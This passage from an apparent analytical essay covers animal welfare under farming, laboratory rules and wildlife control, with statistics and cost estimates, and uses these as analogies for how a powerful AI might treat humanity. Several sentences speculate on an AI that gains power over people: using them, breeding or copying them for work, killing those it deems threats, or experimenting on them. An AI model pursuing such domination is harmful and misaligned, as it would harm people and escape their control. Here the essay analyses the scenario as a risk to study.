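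Bastian and colleagues followed this up in 2012 by showing meat eaters a picture of a cow or a sheep. People who read that the animal was going to an abattoir attributed less of a mind to it than those who read that it was moving to another field. In another experiment, participants who expected to eat meat a few minutes later also played down the animal's mind, and those who did so most felt less bad about the meal. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian described a tree kangaroo to people who had probably never heard of it. Learning that locals ate it made them think it was less able to suffer, whether or not people had killed it.

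These were short experiments, and they measured what people said about animals rather than how they would run a farm. But they raise a problem for the earlier model, which treated an agent's need for animals and the weight it gives their welfare as separate choices. If needing an animal makes people care less about it, then using animals harms them both directly and by reducing concern for their welfare. An agent that started with a moderate welfare weight might persuade itself to adopt a small one once the animals became valuable. An AI might not do this if it had no need to feel comfortable about what it did.

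### Whether laws and pledges reduce suffering

The EU has the longest record of trying to improve the lives of hens without giving up eggs. In 1999 it passed a ban on bare cages that took effect in 2012, but 13 member states had not fully complied by then. Many farmers moved their hens into "enriched" cages, which have a little more room, a nest and perches.

The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that a hen avoids about 2,313 hours of hurtful pain by moving from a bare cage to a cage-free barn, and 1,410 hours by moving there from a furnished cage. Moving from a bare cage to a furnished one therefore achieves about 900 hours, or 39%, of the reduction. For annoying pain, it achieves only about 12%. This seems to fit the model's prediction that people who give animal welfare a small weight will make cheap improvements. The expensive move from furnished cages to cage-free barns has taken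 much longer.

Nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition against cages, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had breached its duty by not giving citizens a new timetable, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026). By then the Commission had said it would propose rules for chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027.

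A leaked draft would give egg producers 12 years to get rid of existing cages, so some hens could still be in them in 2040, 22 years after the petition campaign began. About 135 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU flock, were in enriched cages in 2025. The draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks after five years. FarmingUK expects the formal proposal on 9 December, and the text may change before then.

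The costs are low. The Commission estimates an extra 0.3 euro cents per egg, including 0.1 for ending the killing of chicks, and a rise of about 0.53% in egg prices. If a hen lays 350 eggs in her life, the other 0.2 cents comes to 70 cents per hen. If the Commission averaged the cost over all eggs, including those that are already cage-free, the figure for each hen that leaves a cage would be about €2. She would avoid 1,410 hours of hurtful pain and about 4,000 hours of annoying pain. A society that waits until 2040 to make this change is giving either very little weight to hens or a great deal to farmers' existing investments.

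Proposition 12 instead regulates what Californian shops sell, wherever the animals lived. It requires that an animal be able to lie down, stand up, turn around and stretch its limbs. A breeding sow must have at least 24 square feet, whereas a standard crate for pregnant sows is about two feet by seven, or 14 square feet. According to the Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), even large pork companies that wanted the law overturned now supply California.

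The Center, which campaigns for the law, adds that over 45% of American pork already comes from farms without these crates, while California and Massachusetts together buy only 6%. It uses these figures to argue that nobody is forcing farmers elsewhere to change. But with so much crate-free pork already available, some companies may simply have sent that pork to California. Not all crate-free farms give sows 24 square feet, so the law must have changed some barns, but it may have helped far fewer sows than the number that supply California's pork.

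The law has certainly affected prices. Joe Maxwell, a hog farmer in Missouri, says in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’* (Moynihan 2026) that he gets about 5% more for hogs he sells in California. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that average prices there for the pork cuts covered by the law rose about 20% in the months after enforcement began, and that California's share of national fresh pork sales fell from about 10% to 8%. So the law probably reduced the number of pigs as well as giving some of them more room.

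Lower pork sales are good for pigs, but not necessarily for animals overall. A pig provides about as much meat as 40 or 50 chickens. If chicken replaced even a tenth of the lost pork, four or five more broilers would live and die for each pig that farmers didn't raise. Nobody has shown that Proposition 12 did this, but a welfare rule like this one, which covers pork and eggs but not broilers, creates the risk.

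Congress may cancel the law. The farm bill that the House passed in April 2026 would do so, but the Senate's version would not. Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* announces that campaigners have defeated the attempt. However, SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December House Republicans were still warning their leaders that the provision could stop the whole bill from passing.

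Companies have made promises of their own, often under pressure from campaigners. The share of American hens outside cages rose from roughly one in ten in the mid-2010s to about four in ten by 2024. State laws also helped, and Compassion in Food Business (2024) lists ten states that ban the production of eggs in battery cages, nine of which also ban their sale. Promises about broilers, which vastly outnumber hens, have gone worse. In 2024 KFC's business in the UK and Ireland dropped its commitment to slower-growing birds. The most likely reason is cost, since an extra fraction of a cent per egg is much easier to absorb than an extra dollar per kilogram of meat.

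On the whole, more concern for welfare has improved the lives of individual animals, especially where the improvement was cheap. It hasn't stopped total suffering from growing, because the number of animals has grown faster than their lives have improved. The 1.6 billion land animals that farmers added in 2024 are about 12 times the number of hens in EU cages. That growth comes from people's demand for meat, and would presumably have caused more suffering if nobody had cared about welfare.

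### Whether farm animals gain by being born

The discussion so far has considered the pain of farm animals but no benefit that might offset it. In 1896 the English writer Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because without it there would hardly be any pigs. On this view, a farmer does the pig a favour by giving it a life, even though that life ends early. If Stephen is right, the hen may be better off than the ant after all, or at least better off than if it had never been bred.

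Henry Salt, a campaigner for animal rights, called this argument "the logic of the larder" and replied in 1914 that it confused existing with not existing. Someone who is already alive can be glad to have been born, but a pig that is never bred doesn't exist and so loses nothing. He also pointed out that the argument would excuse breeding a being in order to mistreat it, since the breeder could claim to have done it a kindness.

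Salt's second point is more convincing. Parents can't justify starving their child by saying it would otherwise not exist. But his first point is a problem for both sides. If a pig can't gain by coming into existence, it is hard to see how a caged hen can lose by it, and we want to say that something has gone wrong when a farmer breeds a hen for a life of pain. We can say so without comparing her to a hen that was never bred, because a world with her in it contains thousands of hours of pain that a world without her doesn't.

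The pleasures in her life raise the same question. The earlier model counts only lives that contain more suffering than good, so under it a farm can never come out better than an empty field. Someone who also counts happiness would prefer a farm of contented animals to no farm. They could agree with Stephen about those animals and also agree with Salt that the farmer still owes them decent treatment. For that person, whether use is worse than indifference depends on how good or bad the animals' lives are.

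People who know farms well judge some farm animals' lives to be good and others bad. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), written with his fellow agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, Bailey Norwood rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. He gave beef cattle 6, dairy cows 4 and broiler chickens 3, but pigs −2 and caged hens −8. If he is right, eating beef creates lives worth living, while eating eggs from caged hens creates miserable ones.

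Norwood's score for broilers is hard to accept given the pain estimates. The reductions in *Improving hen welfare* imply that a conventional broiler spends about 49 hours in disabling pain, 340 in hurtful pain and 300 in annoying pain, out of roughly 1,000 hours of life. If these hours don't overlap, the bird has a little over 300 hours free of pain, and sleeps through many of them. It would need to enjoy its waking hours without pain a great deal to make up for two days of disabling pain. But nobody has measured chickens' enjoyment in the same way, so he could still be right.

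Most land animals on farms probably have lives worse than no life at all, because so many of them are broilers and caged hens, but no one can say with confidence how much worse. The evidence is thinner for farmed fish, and there is hardly any for shrimp. On this evidence, indifference would be better than farming for the animals people farm in the largest numbers, but worse for some cattle if happiness counts as well as suffering.

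Stephen's argument applies less neatly to an AI that gains power over people, because eight billion people already exist and most want to go on living. Salt's objection gives no reason to discount that interest. Being used on tolerable terms could easily be better for them than being killed by an indifferent AI. Salt's objection would matter again if the AI bred more people, or copied them, because it still needed their work.

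## What laboratory rules show about a small weight on welfare

A scientist who studies cancer in mice uses them for information, much as a farmer uses hens for eggs. In much of the world, the scientist must first get permission, which depends partly on how much the mice will suffer. Animal experiments therefore show how much difference it makes when people who use animals must also give some weight to the animals' welfare.

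### How many animals laboratories use

The MSPCA's *Animals Used in Research* gives the best global estimate, 192.1 million animals a year. The estimate dates from 2015 and combines official statistics from 37 countries with predictions for 142 others, based on how many papers their scientists published. About 80 million of these animals went through scientific procedures. Most of the rest were animals that laboratories either killed for their tissues or bred but never used.

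More recent official counts come from the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026), the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) and APHIS's *Annual Report Summary* (2026). (APHIS is the inspection service of the US Department of Agriculture.)

| | Great Britain, 2025 | EU and Norway, 2023 | United States, fiscal year 2025 |
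|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in experiments, tests and teaching | 1.32 million | 8.08 million | 0.63 million |
| Breeding of genetically altered animals | 1.22 million | about 1 million | not counted |
| Severe | 1.3% | 8.7% | no such rating |
| Painful, without pain relief | – | – | 7.7% |
| Main animals left out | most invertebrates | most invertebrates | rats, mice and birds bred for research; fish |

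The rats and mice missing from the American count probably make up nearly all the mammals in American laboratories. Carbone (2021), in *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, obtained records from 16 large research institutions. In a year, these institutions had used 5.56 million rats and mice and 39,024 mammals of the kinds the law covers, or about 142 to one. If the same ratio held for all 780,070 covered mammals nationwide, laboratories would use about 111 million rats and mice a year. The ratio varied so much between institutions that Carbone gives a range of 21 to 195 million.

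Bailoo, Panicker and Bennett (2021), in *#FactCheckNeeded*, object that 16 universities can't represent 966 registered institutions. Seven private facilities held over a quarter of the covered animals, and companies may use proportionally fewer mice. Carbone told Salon (*A study that attempts to count the number of rodents*, 2021) that he could not be certain of the number of rodents.

The Merck Veterinary Manual gives a much lower estimate of 25 to 30 million. For 30 million to be right, the other institutions would have to use about 33 rats and mice for each covered animal, instead of 142. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Carbone's figure includes mice that laboratories used only for breeding or killed because they had the wrong genes. The lowest estimates, around 11 million, are hard to believe because 16 institutions would then account for half the national total. If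 Carbone is right, the global figure could be closer to 290 million, because the 2015 estimate included only about 15 million animals in American experiments.

### What counts as severe

British scientists need a licence for any procedure that might hurt a vertebrate, or a cephalopod such as an octopus, at least as much as a skilfully inserted needle. Afterwards they report how bad it actually was. The Home Office uses five ratings:

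- *Sub-threshold*: it hurt less than the needle would have.
- *Non-recovery*: the animal was under general anaesthetic throughout and never woke up.
- *Mild*: any suffering was slight or brief.
- *Moderate*: the animal was clearly disturbed, but its life was not in danger. Most surgery with good pain relief belongs here.
- *Severe*: the animal's health or behaviour was very far from normal, for instance because of a long illness in which it needed help to eat and drink.

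The EU uses similar ratings but counts sub-threshold procedures as mild. American laboratories report whether a procedure was painful and whether the animal received drugs for the pain, so the American percentage can't be compared with the other two. The British ratings leave out harm from transport and housing, so a mouse that has blood taken once and spends the rest of its life in a cramped cage would count as mild.

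In Great Britain, severe procedures fell from roughly 49,000 in 2024 to 17,000 in 2025, or from 3.4% to 1.3% of all procedures. Such a large fall in one year may have more to do with which projects were running than with better care. The EU's record is more convincing because it covers a longer period. Severe uses there fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while total uses fell by 10%.

Some of the worst suffering comes from a few methods. One way to make monoclonal antibodies (identical copies of an immune protein) is to grow antibody-producing tumour cells in a mouse's abdomen and drain off the fluid that builds up. Laboratories in the EU and Norway used this method on 35,981 animals in 2023, almost all of them in France. According to the European Commission, 95% of uses of this method were severe. A non-animal alternative exists, and British laboratories did not use the mouse method in 2025.

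Other methods require the animal to suffer or die. Tests to find the dose or concentration that kills half the animals caused severe suffering to 9,294 rodents in the EU and Norway in 2023. In the United States, APHIS lists 48,436 animals whose pain was not minimised, and three-quarters of them were hamsters and guinea pigs. The list includes about 26% of the hamsters used in laboratories but less than 2% of the dogs. People's greater sympathy for dogs may explain some of this difference, but scientists also use hamsters and guinea pigs to study infections and test vaccines, and treating the symptoms could spoil the results.

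### How reviewers weigh harm against benefit

The rules in most countries draw on three principles, now known as the 3Rs, that William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in their 1959 book *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*. *Replacement* means using a method that needs no animals, *reduction* means getting the same information from fewer animals, and *refinement* means making each animal suffer less. As an example of refinement, Smithsonian Magazine reports that laboratories around the world changed how they pick up rodents after researchers showed in 2010 that lifting them by the tail makes them more anxious than guiding them through a tunnel or lifting them in cupped hands.

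The principles can conflict. Using the same dog in several experiments reduces the number of dogs needed, but that dog suffers more. EU law therefore restricts reuse and forbids it when researchers expect the next procedure to be severe.

Scientists who apply for a licence explain the experiment's purpose, its likely benefits and how they will limit the animals' suffering. In Germany, according to BfR's *Questions and answers on animal experiments, alternative methods and animal experiment numbers*, the experiment must be essential for a purpose the law allows, and there must be no other method that can answer the question. The scientists must also reduce pain as far as the experiment permits. Reviewers then weigh the remaining harm against the expected benefit.

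A calculation with invented numbers shows what to expect from such a review. Suppose an experiment is worth 1,000 units to the reviewers and would cause 100 mice 4 units of suffering each. Pain relief would prevent 3 of those 4 units but reduce the experiment's value by half a unit per mouse. Reviewers who give welfare a weight of more than 1/6 will insist on the pain relief. The experiment is then worth 950 units to them and the mice suffer 100 units in total, so the reviewers will refuse permission only if their welfare weight is above 9.5. Reviewers with a weight between 1/6 and 9.5 will require pain relief and then approve the experiment.

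Real committees behave roughly this way. Doctors Against Animal Experiments' *Over 99 percent of all animal experiment applications in Germany are approved* puts the German rejection rate at 0.83% for 2022 to 2024. The group campaigns against animal experiments, but its figures come from the licensing authorities. In Sweden, committees approved most applications between 1989 and 2000, but *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* reports that 18.1% passed only after changes, mostly refinements.

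Review may be useful even when few applications are rejected, because the prospect of it may discourage scientists from proposing the worst experiments. Nobody has established what the right rejection rate would be. But there are signs that many reviews are superficial. Strittmatter (2019) argues that German authorities can check only whether an application is plausible, and that this makes approval a formality. A review of 12 studies, summarised in Faunalytics' *How Ethics Committees Review Animal Research*, found that committees often approved experiments without thoroughly discussing alternatives, benefits or scientific validity. Some committees took an applicant's credentials or earlier funding as a sign that the study was good.

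Committees do sometimes refuse to approve experiments. The Scientist's *Swiss Researchers Struggle to Get Animal Experiments Approved* describes how Adriano Aguzzi, who infects mice with fatal brain diseases in Zurich, lost a licence he had renewed every three years with the same application. The experiment had not changed, so the reviewers had presumably become stricter.

### Painkillers and genetically altered mice

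Pain relief is a good test of whether scientists follow the rules, because it is cheap and usually compatible with the research. Stokes, Flecknell and Richardson looked at published studies in which rats or mice had surgery. The share that reported giving a painkiller that acts throughout the body rose from 10% in 2000–2001 to 20% in 2005–2006. Some scientists probably gave painkillers without reporting them, and some anaesthetics also dull pain, so the true figures were probably higher. Still, papers usually report the methods that scientists consider important.

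Among the species that American law covers, 79% of the animals in painful procedures received drugs for the pain in 2025, according to official figures. Carbone's figures for 2018 imply 82%. Most of these animals get some relief, but the share has not grown in seven years, perhaps because drugs would interfere with many of the remaining experiments.

Even when each animal gets better care, a new use can greatly increase the number of animals. To find out what a gene does, scientists often breed mice in which it doesn't work. If each parent has one working copy and one broken copy, only a quarter of their young will have two broken copies. A scientist who wants 100 such mice has to breed about 400, and one who wants 100 mice in which two unrelated genes don't work may need to breed about 1,600. Some of the others can serve as controls or as parents of the next generation, but laboratories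 kill many of them.

*Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics* counts 9.56 million animals that EU laboratories bred and killed in 2022 without using them in experiments. It attributes 5.9 million of these to maintaining genetically altered lines. That year, laboratories in the EU and Norway experimented on 8.39 million animals that had not been used before.

Most genetically altered mice probably suffer less than animals in experiments. In Great Britain, 89% of breeding procedures in 2025 involved altered animals with no harmful effects from the alteration, up from 70% in 2015. But these mice did not exist before scientists learned to alter their genes, and their numbers can grow while the treatment of each one improves.

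Trends in the number of laboratory animals used differ by country. British procedures fell until 2001, rose to a peak in 2015 and are now at their lowest since the current law took effect in 1986. German laboratories used or killed 1.95 million animals in 2024, 8.2% fewer than the year before, according to BfR's *Less than two million laboratory animals for the first time*. But *An infographic on laboratory animal veterinarians* reports that South Korea's total rose 6.5-fold between 2008 and 2022, to nearly 5 million. Canada used about 3.7 million animals in 2024, up from 2 million in 1985.

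These rules apply reduction mainly to the number of animals each experiment needs. Reduction does not limit how many experiments a country carries out, and the University of Cambridge points out that totals can rise as institutions expand, even if each study uses fewer animals.

Changes in the share of cases classed as severe can also mislead. In Spain this share rose from 5.8% to 7.8% in 2024, mostly because the total number of cases fell by 22.5% after a temporary surge in research on fish farms. The number of severe cases rose only from about 66,000 to 69,000. AnimaNaturalis' *Animal experimentation in Spain declines in numbers but grows more severe* presents the increase in the share as a troubling trend.

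### Replacing animal tests

In November 2025 the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science, and its first targets have nearly been met. One was for laboratories to use only approved alternatives to the official rabbit test for fever-causing contaminants in medicines by the end of 2025. Laboratories did no such tests on animals that year. The targets for the end of 2026 cover tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergies. In 2025 British laboratories did no animal tests for skin or eye irritation to meet UK requirements, and carried out 31 procedures on mice for skin allergies.

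The strategy also aims to end licences for the forced swim test as a model of depression. In this test, scientists put a mouse in water it cannot escape. The Home Office counted 93 such procedures in 2025, 53 of which were really tests of memory. With the 31 allergy tests, that makes 124 procedures, or about one in every 10,600 experiments. These first targets mostly prevent laboratories from returning to tests they had already given up.

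Later targets are harder and include studies of how drugs move through the bodies of dogs and monkeys. British experiments on dogs rose by 9% in 2025 and those on monkeys by 15%, although the law gives both extra protection. Most of these experiments were safety tests that regulators required.

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to phase out its animal-testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies and eventually other drugs. The agency wants animal studies to become the exception within three to five years. That month the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, announced an office for non-animal methods. In December 2025 the FDA proposed letting developers of some antibodies shorten or skip six-month studies in monkeys.

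It is too early to see much effect from the FDA's plan. American laboratories used 60,920 monkeys and other primates in fiscal 2025, compared with 60,433 the year before, according to APHIS's *Annual Report Summary* (2025). But fiscal 2025 ended in September, only five months after the FDA announced the plan.

The EU's experience shows that an alternative to an animal test doesn't always end the test quickly. Animal tests for fever-causing contaminants, including those on rabbits, fell by 40% between 2018 and 2023, but laboratories still used animals for them 17,770 times, mostly in Spain and France. Over the same period, the use of animals to test industrial chemicals rose by 41%. The European Commission thinks this may be because officials asked companies to supply missing safety data. A rule that protects people from chemicals can therefore increase the number of animals that suffer, even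 while other rules encourage alternatives.

### Laboratories compared with farms

People kill about 460 land animals for food for every animal in the global laboratory estimate. If 8.7% of the 192.1 million laboratory animals suffered severely, as in the EU's experiments, that would be about 17 million a year. In Knowles's British study, 3.3% of broilers could hardly walk. If only those birds counted as severe cases on farms, and the same share applied worldwide, there would be more than 2 billion severe cases. This comparison is crude, but more accurate figures would be unlikely to close a gap this large.

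A laboratory animal also usually has more legal protection than a farmed one. A British scientist needs a licence to do anything to a fish that might hurt as much as a needle prick, whereas most farmed fish around the world are killed without being stunned. But some experiments are worse than anything that normally happens on a farm, because scientists may have to make an animal ill and then let the disease run its course.

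Laboratories can afford more care because each animal is a small part of the cost of research. Some of that care improves the results, since a frightened or sick mouse may give unreliable data, so even a scientist who gave the mouse's welfare no weight could have reason to provide it. The clearest evidence that welfare is given some weight comes from rules that make research slower or more expensive without improving the data. These rules exist, but they seldom stop an experiment that scientists want to do.

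A small weight on welfare therefore does more for laboratory animals than one might expect from the earlier model, but its effect is limited. A farmer can give a hen more room and still get eggs, whereas a scientist studying untreated pain can't relieve it and still get the same information. Only replacing the experiment or giving up on the question would end that suffering.

Defenders of animal research argue that the knowledge is worth this suffering. Bailoo and colleagues think that counting mice distracts from the real question of whether the benefits justify the harm. They argue that without animals, medicine would advance more slowly or people would have to take the risks themselves. This argument is strong when an experiment leads to a vaccine, which could prevent far more suffering than the experiment caused. Animals can benefit too, since about a third of research uses in the EU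 and Norway in 2023 concerned their health, behaviour, nutrition or welfare. But most of those animals were fish, and some of the research may mainly help farmers raise more of them.

The argument is weaker when nobody learns anything from an experiment. Wieschowski, Biernot and colleagues followed up 210 approved animal studies at two German university hospitals and found published results for only 67%, or 58% without counting doctoral theses. Unpublished work can still be useful to the team that did it, but other scientists can't learn from it and may repeat it. When reviewers assume that every experiment will produce valuable knowledge, they approve some that produce none. An AI that overestimated what it would learn from experimenting on people could make the same mistake.

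## Wildlife management and goals about populations

In Britain, a scientist needs a licence to carry out a painful experiment on a pheasant, but a landowner can usually release 5,000 pheasants for guests to shoot without one. The exception is when the birds will live in or near a protected nature site, and those rules exist to protect the site. Laboratory rules concern the individual animal, while people who manage wildlife usually have broader goals, such as the size of a deer herd, the number of birds in the air on a shooting day or the survival of a species.

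A goal about a population can treat animals as a resource, as a fishery does, or value a species for its own sake, as a conservationist does who wants spotted owls to exist. Neither goal depends on how any particular animal lives. If one trout dies and another hatches, the fishery has lost nothing. Many managers do care about individual animals, but that concern is separate from the goal and may conflict with it.

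### Maximum sustainable yield

Fisheries scientists have a formula for the largest catch that people can take every year without using up the population. Suppose *N* animals live in a place that can support at most *K* of them, its carrying capacity. In the simplest model, the population grows each year by

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *r* is the growth rate when there are few animals and plenty of food. A tiny population adds few animals because it has few parents. A population at *K* adds none because deaths match births. If people take exactly one year's growth, the population stays the same size, so the largest repeatable harvest comes at the size where growth is fastest. The slope of the growth curve, *r* − 2*rN*/*K*, is zero when *N* = *K*/2, and growth at that point is *rK*/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield.

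Take a forest that can support 10,000 deer, with *r* = 0.4.

| Deer in the forest | Yearly growth, and so the repeatable harvest |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 640 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 8,000 | 640 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

Hunters who want to shoot as many deer as possible year after year should keep the herd at 5,000 and shoot 1,000 a year. If they shoot 1,100 a year, the herd shrinks until none are left.

The formula has no term for how the deer live or die. A manager who wants 640 deer a year can take them from a herd of 2,000 or a herd of 8,000, though the deer in the larger herd compete much harder for food. The harvest is also the same whether each deer dies from one bullet or after two days in a snare. In 1977 the biologist Peter Larkin wrote a mock epitaph for maximum sustainable yield. He complained that it endangered populations, ignored other species and left out the costs of fishing, but he did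 not complain that it left out how the fish died.

Unlike farming, hunting wild deer reduces the number of animals. These hunters keep 5,000 deer where 10,000 would otherwise live, whereas the agent in the earlier model keeps as many animals as it can. Having a use for animals therefore doesn't always mean creating more of them. Whether fewer deer means less suffering depends partly on whether wild lives contain more suffering than happiness.

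### Pheasants bred for shooting

British pheasant shooting once harvested a wild population, but according to *Negotiating security and resilience*, a study of bird flu planning, commercially reared birds now supply most organised shoots in England and Wales. *Assessing the Likelihood of High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza Incursion* reports that chicks go to a rearing site at a day old and to a large roofless pen at seven weeks. They can fly out at 10 or 11 weeks.

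Nobody knows exactly how many birds shoots release. *A Spatial Analysis of Common Pheasant (Phasianus colchicus) Abundance* (Wilde, Ozsanlav‐Harris and Madden, 2026) gives two recent UK estimates for pheasants, 31.5 million and 47 million a year. Shoots also release about 9 million red-legged partridges and 3 million mallard, according to *Large‐scale correlations between gamebird release and management and animal biodiversity metrics*.

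Keepers are supposed to register their birds with the government. The campaigner Guy Shrubsole obtained the register for England, which listed 26.37 million pheasants in August 2026, up from 25.7 million in January 2024. In *Reported pheasant numbers increase in England as government explores regulatory options*, Shrubsole (2026) calculates that about 16 million are missing from it, assuming a British total of 50 million with 85% in England. But if the lower estimate of 31.5 million for Britain is right, the same 85% gives about 27 million in England, and hardly any are missing.

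Fewer than half of these birds are shot. *Why do many pheasants released in the UK die* (Madden, Hall and Whiteside, 2018) reports a study of tagged pheasants at six sites over three years. Among the birds whose fate was known, 45% were shot, 42% died of other causes before the season ended in February, and 13% were still alive. Foxes were responsible for most of the recorded kills by predators. Madden and colleagues think that rearing leaves the birds badly prepared for the wild, because they grow up in crowded, bare pens with no adults to learn from. They fly poorly, and many never learn to roost off the ground.

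Shoots have a commercial reason to prevent some of these harms. Rearing and releasing a pheasant costs £12.86, so if guests shoot 40% of the birds, each bird shot costs about £32. Suppose that better rearing raised the share to 50%. The shoot could then spend another £3.21 on every chick and still break even, and it would need 200 birds instead of 250 for every 100 shot. Perches might help, since chicks that have them are less likely to be eaten by predators later. But shoots have this reason to prevent a harm only if it reduces the number of birds guests can shoot, which excludes the misery of a breeding hen that still lays and the suffering of a wounded pheasant that nobody finds.

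The existing licences protect the pheasants even less. Under the general licences, shoots must release fewer than 700 birds per hectare of pen inside certain protected sites, or fewer than 1,000 per hectare within 500 metres of one. The limits protect plants, soil and other wildlife, though less crowding probably also spares some pheasants from disease. A shoot that can't meet the conditions must apply for an individual licence. In 2026 the regulator granted 20 of 37 applications for releases near protected bird sites, according to ShootingUK's *SPA gamebird release licences 2026 figures* (2026).

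That may change. The *Call for Evidence on Gamebird Release, Shooting and Welfare during Rearing* from Defra, the environment department, asked about the birds' own welfare as well as their effect on the countryside. It closed on 1 November with more than 35,000 responses, and ministers should receive the findings by March 2027, according to FarmingUK's *Gamebird licensing fears grow as Defra review enters final stages* (2026). The government has not decided whether to extend licensing.

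Releasing gamebirds belongs with farming in this comparison, since tens of millions of birds hatch each year only because people want to shoot them. A released pheasant may well have a better life than a broiler, because it spends part of its life outdoors and can fly away. But released pheasants also give gamekeepers a reason to kill foxes, which are of no use to the people shooting.

### Animals bought for release

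In parts of Asia, people buy captive birds, fish and turtles to set them free, often as a Buddhist or Taoist act of merit. Tomasik cites this trade as a human example of a near miss. Martin Gilbert and colleagues counted the birds on sale for release in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, over 13 months. They estimated an annual turnover of about 690,000 birds, of at least 57 species. The Environment and Animal Society of Taiwan, a campaign group, has estimated that around 200 million animals, including fish and other small creatures, are released there each year.

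Trappers catch many of these animals to sell to people who will release them, and sometimes catch the same ones again. Deaths are harder to count than sales because many animals die before reaching a customer. To supply 690,000 birds, trappers would have to catch about 767,000 if one in ten died before sale, or 1.38 million if half did. Some of the survivors die soon after release because they are weak or because the buyer released them in the wrong habitat.

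The buyer cares about the bird's welfare, and opening the cage probably does help that bird. But the payment also gives the trapper a reason to catch another. The earlier model had only one agent, so it could not represent how one person's concern can give another a reason to do harm. A buyer who cared more might buy more birds. Asking where the birds came from would help, and some Buddhist groups now encourage people to support wildlife rescue or give up meat instead of buying birds to release.

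This trade mostly takes wild birds and puts them in cages, whereas pheasant shoots bring birds into existence.

### Shooting barred owls to save spotted owls

The barred owl, native to eastern North America, spread to the Pacific coast during the twentieth century. There it drives out the northern spotted owl, a smaller relative that had already lost much of its old-growth forest to logging. In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. The shooters play recorded calls to draw the owls close and then shoot them with shotguns.

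There is good evidence that shooting barred owls slows the decline of spotted owls. Wiens and colleagues reported in 2021 on an experiment at five sites, where shooters killed barred owls in some areas and left them alone in others. Spotted owl numbers fell by 0.2% a year where the shooting took place and by 12.1% a year where it did not. At those rates, 1,000 spotted owls would become 980 after ten years with shooting and about 275 without it.

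The plan allows people to kill an average of 15,000 owls a year to save a subspecies that probably has only a few thousand members left. This would be very hard to justify if every owl's life counted equally, but it makes sense if the goal is for spotted owls to continue to exist. The owls are killed because they interfere with a goal about a different bird, not because they are useful to anyone. An AI that valued humanity as a species might similarly protect the species while removing any people it considered a threat to it.

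Opponents also object to the cost, which they estimate at $1.35 billion for the whole plan. They based this on a grant of $4.5 million for killing 1,500 owls, or $3,000 each. The cost could be much lower if later shooting is less expensive or if shooters kill far fewer owls than the plan allows. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to cancel the plan, which left it in force.

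A well-aimed shot kills an owl quickly, though its chicks may starve if they are still in the nest. Most of the suffering in wildlife control comes from slower methods.

### How New Zealand's poisons and traps kill

New Zealand had almost no land mammals before people arrived, and many of its birds have no defence against them. Its Predator Free 2050 programme aims to eliminate possums, rats, stoats, ferrets and weasels from the whole country. 杨 (2026) reports in *举全国之力杀猫，猫怎么成了新西兰公敌？* that the government has added feral cats to the list. Officials say that pet cats are safe, but people still disagree about ownerless strays that live on food from the public.

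The programme is making progress in some places, such as the Otago Peninsula, where a local project has cleared possums, according to the New Zealand Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026). In 2026 the South Island's beech forests dropped trillions of seeds, which feed rats and, through them, stoats. The conservation department is responding with its largest operation yet, covering more than a million hectares in 2026/27, or 12% of public conservation land, according to the New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026). About 367,000 of those hectares will get traps and 1080, a poison that aircraft drop in bait, for NZ$14.1 million, or about $38 a hectare.

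How much the animals suffer depends heavily on the method. For MAF Biosecurity New Zealand's *How humane are our pest control tools?* (2010), a panel of six experts graded poisons from 1 to 8 by how bad their effects are and how long they last, with 8 the worst. These are the grades for possums:

| Poison | How long the harm lasts | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cyanide | minutes | 4 |
| 1080 | hours | 6 |
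| Phosphorus | hours, sometimes days | 6 |
| Zinc phosphide | hours | 6 |
| Pindone | days to weeks | 7.5 |
| Cholecalciferol (vitamin D3) | days | 8 |
| Brodifacoum | days to weeks | 8 |

The panel assumed that every animal eats enough to die, so the grades leave out those that fall ill and recover. In one study of captive possums, the animals looked abnormal about 1 hour 50 minutes after eating 1080 and died after about 11.5 hours on average. They retched, lost their coordination and had spasms. In a field experiment, death took 30 hours on average and almost 94 in the slowest case. Other researchers argue that 1080 dulls awareness, which would mean the animals suffer less than they appear to. But experimenters who tested poisoned possums' responses concluded that the animals lost consciousness only close to death, though they were probably less aware for some time before. The panel had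 little confidence in its grade for 1080.

Brodifacoum stops blood from clotting. *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy* describes rats that became less active and lost their appetite four days after eating the poison. A third later became weak and then paralysed, and the partly paralysed rats lay conscious for an average of 11.4 hours before they died.

Traps can kill much faster. New Zealand's guideline for kill traps requires that all of 10 test animals, or at least 13 of 15, become permanently unconscious within three minutes, so a trap can pass even if 2 of 15 animals stay conscious for longer. MAF Biosecurity New Zealand lists 23 combinations of trap and species, of which 13 passed. Six of the seven traps tested on ferrets failed, although some of the same models passed for possums.

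The law requires an approved poison to kill "as humanely as possible", according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Types of poison, or vertebrate toxic agents*. Brodifacoum is nevertheless approved, partly because its slowness makes it effective. Rats may learn to avoid a bait that makes them ill within an hour, but they keep eating one that leaves them feeling well for days. Cyanide is much kinder to possums, but it is dangerous to handle and people have to lay it on the ground, which is slow work in steep forest. The words "as possible" therefore allow a great deal of suffering when the aim is to kill every rat on an island.

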